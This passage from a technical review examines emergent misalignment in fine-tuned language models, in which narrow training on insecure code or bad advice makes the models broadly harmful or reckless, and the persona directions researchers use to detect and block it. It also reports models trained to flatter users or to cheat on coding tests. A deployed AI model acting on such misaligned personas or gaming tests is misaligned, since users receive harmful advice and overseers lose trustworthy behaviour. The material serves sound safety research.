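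They selected the final ten features for their power to steer, so their steering well is expected. The consistency across datasets is more informative, since this one feature could separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The suppression in fine-tuned copies is also more informative. But subtracting a direction, unlike ablating it, can push a model past neutral toward the opposite trait, so it could offset misalignment that arises elsewhere.

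Two other results fit the idea that the persona existed before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, also caused broad misalignment when the score favoured wrong advice. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably drew on something it already had. Training on just 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" before answering, although such remarks may not describe the cause of the misalignment.

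*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, starts from a description of a trait instead of a fine-tuned model. The method runs a model with two system prompts, one that calls for the trait, such as evil, and one that calls for its opposite, such as kindness. The difference between the model's average activations under the two prompts is the trait's vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can then steer along the vector to suppress the trait, or monitor how far a model's activations extend along it. Later work used vector arithmetic to combine ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

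If political speakers combined traits in the same way, coupling might involve several persona directions, and ablating one would have only a partial effect.

### Why the broad lesson might be easier to learn

A persona explanation still has to account for why training a model on bad medical advice affects more than its medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment limited to medical advice.

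The rank-1 adapter suggests one reason why training on a narrow behaviour can produce a broad one. To learn only the narrow behaviour, the adapter needs a vector a for which a·x is large on medical questions and near zero on everything else, whereas a·x can be large everywhere if the adapter learns the broad behaviour. If all the training questions are medical, both solutions fit them equally well. The adapter would only need to increase the model's activation along a direction that already makes it reckless.

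The same reasoning applies to economics. None of the 200 right-wing answers that Graham and colleagues used to train GPT-4.1 penalised a change in its opinions on prisons. This could also help explain why the rightward shift mostly disappeared when they added everyday questions with ordinary answers, since those examples do penalise a change of persona.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

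Nadaf tested the idea more directly by finding the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description.

For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences, a set called a subspace. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Differences in writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.801), so being shared across domains isn't unique to personas. But the common part of the persona subspaces overlapped with that of the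 style subspaces by only 0.182, so most of it isn't style.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, while a random vector produced none.

Removing the persona subspace from the weight updates had almost no effect. When Nadaf stopped the trained matrices from learning to write along that subspace, 26.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because they trained different parts of the model. A plausible reason for the difference in results is that a matrix that can't write along the persona subspace can still write something else that makes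 later, unchanged parts of the network activate the persona.

The same explanation may apply to the coupling that survived when Zhang and colleagues froze the output weights of their general political neurons.

The main weakness of the activation result is that the model stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character. This is a serious problem for a study of coupling, because if the model hasn't learned the trained opinion, the result can't show whether that opinion would have spread to other topics.

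Removing the persona subspace after ordinary fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Removing a random subspace again had no effect. This test is more relevant under the definition of mediation used for political opinions, because the model had already learned the behaviour. The persona subspace mediates part of the effect, and the rest may depend on other directions that fine-tuning recruits.

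Nadaf's measurements of the first training step partly support the accumulation account. The first step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. But a first step on harmless chat pushed it at least as far in that direction as either. Much of the early movement seems to come from fine-tuning itself, and a small part seems to depend on the implied speaker.

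### Directions that don't match

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the common direction and the persona explanation. They noticed that the datasets behind the common direction all have the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They extracted directions from models trained on other formats and compared them with the cosine:

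| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes, both as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice as chat and as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice as chat and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the same medical content as computer code reduced the similarity to well below that between two different subjects in the same format. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

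They then tried ablation across formats. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. If both directions represented one evil persona, ablating either should have lowered the rate.

Ablation itself may have caused the increase. It sets the activations' value along a direction to zero, but activations have no natural zero point, so zero may not be neutral. Suppose the medical model's activations usually have a value of −3 along the insecure-code direction, where negative values go with safe answers. Changing −3 to 0 would then have the same effect as steering 3 units toward misalignment. Replacing the value with the original model's average would avoid this problem, and ablating a random direction at the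 same layer would show how much damage ablation does regardless of direction.

Nadaf found that the realised shifts in three published models were very similar, scoring 0.90 against 0.11 for matched random adapters. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the models had learned medical, financial and sports advice, all in the format where Li and colleagues also find a common direction.

### Distance from the training data

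Li and colleagues tested another way to predict where misalignment spreads. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 new prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

This figure makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation. Averaging 20 values removes most of the noise, so a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts could produce −0.73 across groups. The correlation they report also comes from the layer that worked best. On the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data tended to be more open-ended,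 which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Their case against personas rests on a comparison with prompting. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning can't be a general switch to an evil persona. But the average combines very different results. In Gemma-3, the correlation was +0.69 with the evil prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning, which supports their argument well. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, which doesn't support it at all.

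The results are also consistent with a persona that some prompts bring out more than others. A person may be more reckless when giving advice than when writing code, and a model that imitates such people could learn the same pattern. But Li and colleagues do rule out a persona that takes over equally on all prompts, at least in most of their models.

The distance rule looks less promising for political opinions. GPT-4.1 moved almost as far on other topics as on new economics questions, which wouldn't happen if the shift faded quickly with distance. Researchers would need to measure distance in the model's activations to check this, because criminal justice may be closer to economics in the activations than a reader would guess. Format could also matter, since a right-wing direction learned from academic economics answers might not match one learned from chatty answers about country music,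 even though both datasets moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

### Blocking the persona during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning tests a proposed cause by preventing the model from using it during training. The experiments in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* started with models trained on insecure code. The researchers found the main directions in which activations had changed, read the texts whose activations extended furthest along each, and selected the directions that seemed to involve crime, violence or secrets. They then trained the original model again on the same code, removing these directions from its activations at every step, and tested the resulting model without any intervention.

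Misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Nadaf's experiment did not produce this result. The difference may be partly due to the task, because giving reckless advice is already part of being a reckless speaker, whereas a model can write a security flaw without representing any bad character.

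Removing a direction changes the activations that later layers receive and stops the training signal from passing back through that direction. Follow-up experiments tested these effects separately. In one of the two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it did nothing, but blocking only the training signal achieved most of the benefit. Blocking the signal on its way to all earlier layers differs from Nadaf's restriction on weight updates, so the two results don't contradict each other.

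Pushing a model toward a persona during training can also keep it from learning that persona, while pushing it away can make it learn the persona more strongly. Suppose the training answers require a level of 5 along a persona direction and the original model is at 0. If researchers add 5 throughout training, the model has nothing to learn along that direction, and it returns to 0 when they stop. If they subtract 3 instead, the model has to learn a shift of 8 to fit the data, and it keeps that shift afterwards.

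Runjin Chen and colleagues used the first method to prevent unwanted traits. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt tried the second in a 7-billion-parameter model, and that misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent.

Researchers could adapt concept ablation fine-tuning to opinions with few changes. They would train a model on right-wing economics, find the directions that changed, and repeat the training with the directions that seem to describe a kind of speaker removed. If the model still learned the economics but kept its old views on prisons, that would be good evidence that a persona had linked the two topics. They would need to choose the directions carefully, because removing everything that looks political would test for a left-right axis instead.

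### Predicting how far a persona spreads

If one persona drives behaviour in every domain, the rate in one domain should predict the rate in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers, and varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. They converted each rate p to z = Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and found that

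z(new domain) ≈ α + β·z(trained domain).

For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted all five models. For example, with a slope of β = 0.63 and an invented intercept of α = −0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions (z = 0) would do so for 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions (z = 1), it would do so for 55 per cent of those about home repairs.

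A single persona would produce this kind of line. Suppose the persona's strength is s, and the rate in each domain d follows z(d) = a(d) + b(d)·s. Eliminating s leaves a linear relationship between any two domains, with a slope equal to the ratio of their b values. A line doesn't prove that there is a single persona, however, because several separate changes that grow together during training would also produce one.

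Training only some of the model's layers is one way to tell these apart. With a single persona, the slope should be the same whichever layers are trained, but for unsafe advice it varied. In the example of medical advice and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Late layers can apparently learn the unsafe medical answers partly without the component that spreads them to other topics.

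Flattery, by contrast, spread almost completely to new domains, and the choice of layers made little difference. The political shifts in GPT-4.1 look more like the flattery result, though the scales aren't directly comparable.

The predictions were also less reliable for unsafe answers than for flattery. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on a model they had left out of the fit, it typically explained 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for flattery.

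In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effects of training spread between system prompts instead of topics. They propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this persona should therefore affect behaviour under many prompts, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character should affect only that character.

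Researchers trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under one of 15 prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The further a prompt's activations were from the default before training, the narrower the trained behaviour tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

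To test whether distance was the cause, the researchers trained the model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it a behaviour under that prompt. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. But it also fell to 16.9 in a comparison where they trained the model to make one unrelated character imitate another, which hardly changed the distance. Nearly half of the drop may therefore come from the extra training, although the same comparison increased narrowness for cheating.

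This work suggests a simple experiment on opinions. A researcher could train one copy of a model on right-wing economics with no system prompt, and another on the same answers with a system prompt that introduces a free-market economist. If Zhao and colleagues are right, then when both copies are tested without the prompt, the second copy's views on prisons should have changed much less than the first's.

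### What is untested for opinions

For ordinary opinions, the evidence for personas still comes almost entirely from what models write. Graham and colleagues list a test with persona vectors as future work. Gilg and colleagues looked inside models with different personas, but they measured preferences among tasks, and their main personas came from prompts. One of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used is about political beliefs, but the judge scored the answers for malice and illegality, not political leaning.

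A devout trade unionist who favours high taxes and opposes abortion would be a good test case for telling a persona from a left-right axis. Before fine-tuning an open model, researchers could find its directions for this persona by having it read the same text after different descriptions of the writer. They would then fine-tune the model on the unionist's answers about wages and test whether it moves right on abortion. If a persona causes that shift, ablating the persona directions should reverse it without erasing what the model learned about wages. Ablating an ordinary left-right direction or a random one should not reverse the shift.

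## Why a shared component is hard to pin down

Researchers can find a direction that several topics seem to share, and remove the coupling by ablating it, even when the model has no separate component for what those topics share. Suppose each number in a small activation vector represents one idea, and three topics each draw on two of the three ideas:

economics = (1, 1, 0)/√2, policing = (1, 0, 1)/√2, health = (0, 1, 1)/√2.

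The first number might represent poverty, which matters to economics and policing; the second, public spending, which matters to economics and health; and the third, drug use, which matters to policing and health. None of these ideas matters to all three topics. Each topic's direction has length 1, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5 because they share one of their two ideas. If training moves the model a distance of 1 along the economics direction, its scores on policing and health each move by 0.5.

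A researcher looking for a shared direction might average the three topic directions and rescale the result to length 1, which gives m = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its cosine with each topic direction is 2/√6, or about 0.816. Ablating m changes each pairwise dot product from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.816², or about −0.17, so training on right-wing economics would now move policing slightly to the left. This happens even though m is only an average of directions that overlap in pairs. Ablating m also removes two-thirds of the shift on economics itself.

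A model that does have a general political lean s can produce the same numbers. If each topic's direction is (s + t)/√2, where t is perpendicular to s and different for every topic, the cosines between topics are 0.5, the average has a cosine of 0.816 with each topic, and ablating the average leaves −0.17. A researcher therefore can't tell from the angles between the topic directions which kind of model they have.

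Changing the training data could help distinguish overlapping ideas from a general lean. Suppose the economics questions involve public spending but not poverty. Training on them should change opinions on health but not policing in the model with overlapping ideas, and change both in the model with a general lean. Chen and colleagues similarly screened out questions related to other topics, and GPT-3.5's opinions on those topics still changed. But screening by topic can miss ideas that two topics share.

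Overlap also makes interventions spill over. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper bound on the unintended effect of changing feature j by an amount δ. The bound grows with

δ² Σ (fₖ·fⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every other feature k. Two other topics with a cosine of 0.5 give a sum of 0.5, but many tiny overlaps can add up to more. For 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 8.

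Miller and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder to keep its features nearly perpendicular and adapted Gemma-2-2B to work with it. When they replaced a feature representing the name "Mike" with one representing the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the arithmetic problem. The same training could test whether overlap explains coupling, because coupling between topics with nearly perpendicular features would need another cause. However, the adapted model may not link opinions the way the original does.

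### What a successful probe leaves open

Information that is easy to detect in a model's activations may have little effect on its output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Munigety found sparse features that were strongly active for one name, but more selective features tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording or content of the prompts, the features often stayed active but affected the answer much less.

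Political probes may have the same problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues got their best accuracy (0.90) from a late head, in layer 30 of 32. Kim and colleagues couldn't change the slant of Llama-2's text by steering only late heads.

A probe that merges several political dimensions into one direction can also seem to pass an ablation test. Suppose a model represents economic views with one number and social views with another, and positive values are right-wing. Consistent right-wingers are at (1, 1) and consistent left-wingers at (−1, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates them perfectly, and ablating it moves both groups to (0, 0), where no probe can tell them apart. This looks like proof of a single political axis, even though the model has two.

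A libertarian text at (1, −1) would reveal the mistake, because it scores zero on the supposed axis. Ablating that axis would leave the text's clear positions on taxes and abortion unchanged.

Polarised data make the mistake more likely because they contain few such mixed cases. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a second dimension that the one-dimensional system behind Community Notes had missed. Users of the social network X write these notes to correct posts, and rate each other's notes. X places raters and notes on one axis and publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

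Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two axes, using 212.9 million ratings. One axis matched left-right politics, and the other, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was almost as large and largely independent of the first. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third improved them little.

Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the trust axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful. But X's one-axis model leaves out trust, so it can't record that people at one end of the trust axis support them.

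Votes in Congress may have the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2014 study by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showing that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension fits legislators' votes well even if they differ on several underlying issues. Researchers who train probes could reduce this problem by choosing texts in which economic and social views are uncorrelated, with as many libertarian and religious socialist texts as consistently partisan ones.

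They could also copy a test from the Community Notes experiment. Andreou and Sirivianos left out all notes on COVID and Ukraine, learned a second dimension for raters from the other topics, and found that this dimension still predicted how people rated the excluded notes.

### What patching and ablation leave open

Activation patching can transfer an opinion without showing where training changed the model, as with the political neurons. A search for the attention heads behind emergent misalignment has the same problem. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards a misalignment direction.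 Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads among the 368 candidates would be about 0.001.

Haseeb and Tahir could trace the direction at layer 23, but they point out that misalignment may first arise elsewhere. It is similarly unclear whether a change in a head's output starts in that head, because the output depends on every earlier layer. Researchers could test whether training changed the head itself by putting only its retrained weights into the original model, where it would receive the same inputs as before training.

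The method may also explain some of the overlap between the three lists. All three copies came from the same model, and Haseeb and Tahir computed the directions from the same answers, which the medical copy had written. Some heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning because they strongly influence layer 23. Tracing the heads in a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would show whether the same ones rank highly there too.

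Ablation, by contrast, can miss a component that has backups, like the single-word features in Llama. Munigety ablated fifteen name-selective features in GPT-2 at once, and the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. Those features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, so much of the information about names could lie elsewhere.

Checking only whether GPT-2 still chose the right name also hid part of the effect. Before any ablation, its raw score for the right name was on average 3.73 higher than its score for the wrong one, or odds of about 42 to 1. Ablating one feature lowered this gap by about 0.7, which would reduce the odds to about 21 to 1 without changing the answer. Researchers who record only which option a model picks can likewise miss a large change in its opinions.

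### Steering works on some questions and backfires on others

An average steering effect can hide large differences between questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 behaviours in two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured

score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

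at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's *steerability*. For several behaviours, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering made the behaviour less likely.

If 60 per cent of questions have a slope of 1 and 40 per cent have a slope of −0.5, the average slope is 0.4, and steering seems to work. A political direction could therefore appear to move a whole topic when it shifts the answers to only some of the questions as intended, and a different set of questions might reverse the result.

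Part of the variation came from the answer format. Models were often easier to steer towards an answer when it was "Yes" than when it was "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the examples they used to compute the vectors. For some behaviours, it also mattered whether the answer was option A or B.

Steering can also make a model more decisive without changing which side it prefers. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses a matrix called a conceptor, which acts on several directions at once. On 300 political questions, the conceptor raised the share of left-wing choices in Gemma-2-2B from 70 to 84 per cent. Right-wing choices fell only from 22 to 16 per cent, while neutral choices fell from 8 per cent to zero, so more than half of the gain on the left could have come from the neutral options.

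Even a reliable effect may not be evidence of a shared component if the intervention is broad. Gurgurov and colleagues steered 256 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads at once, enough to affect many separate topic representations.

### A test of mediation

To test whether a component carries opinion changes from one topic to another, researchers would need to train a model on one topic and then intervene in it. With ten topics, they could train the model on A, use B to F to measure the coupling, and use G to J to find the component.

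1. **Train on topic A.** Fine-tune one copy of an open model on right-wing answers and another on left-wing answers to the same questions.
2. **Measure topics B to F.** Subtract the left-wing copy's mean score from the right-wing copy's and halve the result. This is the coupling. Any change that both copies have in common, such as a drier tone, cancels out.
3. **Find the component without using B to F.** For example, find a direction v that separates left-wing from right-wing statements on topics G to J.
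4. **Block the component in the trained copies.** Replace each activation h with h − (h·v − h₀·v)v, where h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text. This undoes the change that training made along v and leaves the original value in place.
5. **Add the component to the original model.** Move its activations along v by the average amount that training did, and check whether its opinions on B to F shift in the same way.
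6. **Check topic A.** The trained copies should keep much of their new opinion on A and still answer ordinary questions well.

Losing some of the new opinion on topic A is acceptable, because a component that all political topics share should also carry part of the change on A. But some of the opinion should remain, unlike the bad advice, which disappeared completely when Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training.

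Blocking any direction might disturb the model enough to reduce coupling, so the result needs a comparison with a random direction. Blocking a random direction is too weak a control, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of the length of the change that training made. A fairer control adds a random vector as long as the change made by blocking v.

Another control uses a direction from non-political fine-tuning, such as the average change in activations after training on cooking answers in the same format. If blocking this direction also removes the political coupling, the shared component probably reflects a general effect of fine-tuning. This control matters because, in Terry's experiment on sports teams, training on coastal teams and training on Southern teams changed political answers in similar ways.

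Researchers also need a topic-only direction, one that represents only what is specific to topic A. They can get it by finding the direction that separates left from right on A and removing the part that lies along v. Blocking this topic-only direction should weaken the new opinion on A and leave opinions on B to F mostly unchanged. If it reduces the coupling as much as blocking v does, v has no special role.

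The result can be expressed as

share removed = 1 − (coupling with the component blocked / coupling without blocking).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Intervention | Shift on topic A | Coupling (mean shift on B to F) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| Shared component blocked | 0.45 | 0.09 | 70% |
| Random change of equal size | 0.59 | 0.29 | 3% |
| Non-political direction blocked | 0.57 | 0.27 | 10% |
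| Topic-only direction blocked | 0.30 | 0.28 | 7% |

Blocking the component reduces the coupling by 70 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.09, far more than any control does. It also reduces the shift on A by a quarter. If blocking had weakened all the new opinions equally, the coupling would also have fallen by a quarter, to 0.225, so most of the reduction is specific to the other topics.

The share of the coupling that blocking removes is unreliable when the coupling is small. Suppose the true coupling is 0.04 and blocking halves it to 0.02, but each measurement can be wrong by 0.03. The measured values might be 0.07 and −0.01, which give a share of 114 per cent, or 0.01 and 0.05, which give −400 per cent. For this reason, the rightward shift of 0.04 in Gemma-3's free answers would be a poor starting point.

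The shares of an effect attributed to different components needn't add up to 100 per cent. If each of two components can produce the whole effect on its own, blocking only one may leave the effect unchanged, even though blocking both would remove it. Researchers should therefore test promising components together as well as separately.

A share above 100 per cent means blocking reversed the coupling. In the example of economics, policing and health, ablating the average gives 1 − (−0.17/0.5), or about 133 per cent. So a direction can pass much of this test and still be an average of overlapping topics. To rule that out, researchers would have to repeat the test with narrower training questions, such as those on public spending that leave out poverty.

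### How much of the test researchers have done

No study of political opinions has taken all six steps. This table compares some of the main experiments. A dash means the step doesn't apply.

| Study | Trains on one topic and tests others | Finds the component without the test topics | Blocks it after training | Adds it to the original model | Checks the trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Yes | – | No | No | Yes |
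| Tam; Gurgurov and colleagues | No | – | No | Yes | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No, uses all six topics | No, restricts it during training | Yes | Yes |
| Haseeb and Tahir (misalignment) | Yes | New prompts, but no separate topics | Yes | Yes, but scores only activations | Not part of the method |

Nadaf also blocked a component after training, in the experiment that removed a persona subspace from a misaligned model.

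Haseeb and Tahir come closest to the full test. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of its top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced for the same text. They compared this with replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The shares are calculated from the reported rates of misaligned answers:

| Training data | Before blocking | Top five heads replaced | Share removed | Share removed with random heads |
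|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% | 14% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 75% | −9% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 73% | −2% |

Replacing the heads did not make the answers less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact shares are uncertain, especially for the medical model. But replacing each selected set of heads left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of its ten random sets.

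The three heads common to all the models also seemed to have similar effects in each. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the second model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. The copied outputs had between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the second model's own. This is better evidence of a shared cause than finding the same heads on three lists, although the medical model had written all the answers used in the comparison.

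They also replaced the medical model's five heads in a copy trained on good medical advice, and this hardly changed the copy's preference between answers. This suggests that the replacement doesn't push every fine-tuned model towards aligned answers. It can't show that the heads are specific to misalignment, because training on good advice may have barely changed them.

The experiment did not test whether the medical model still gave bad medical advice with its heads replaced. If the bad advice continued, the heads would carry the behaviour from medicine to other subjects. Otherwise, they might just be where the model stores everything it learned from the training data.
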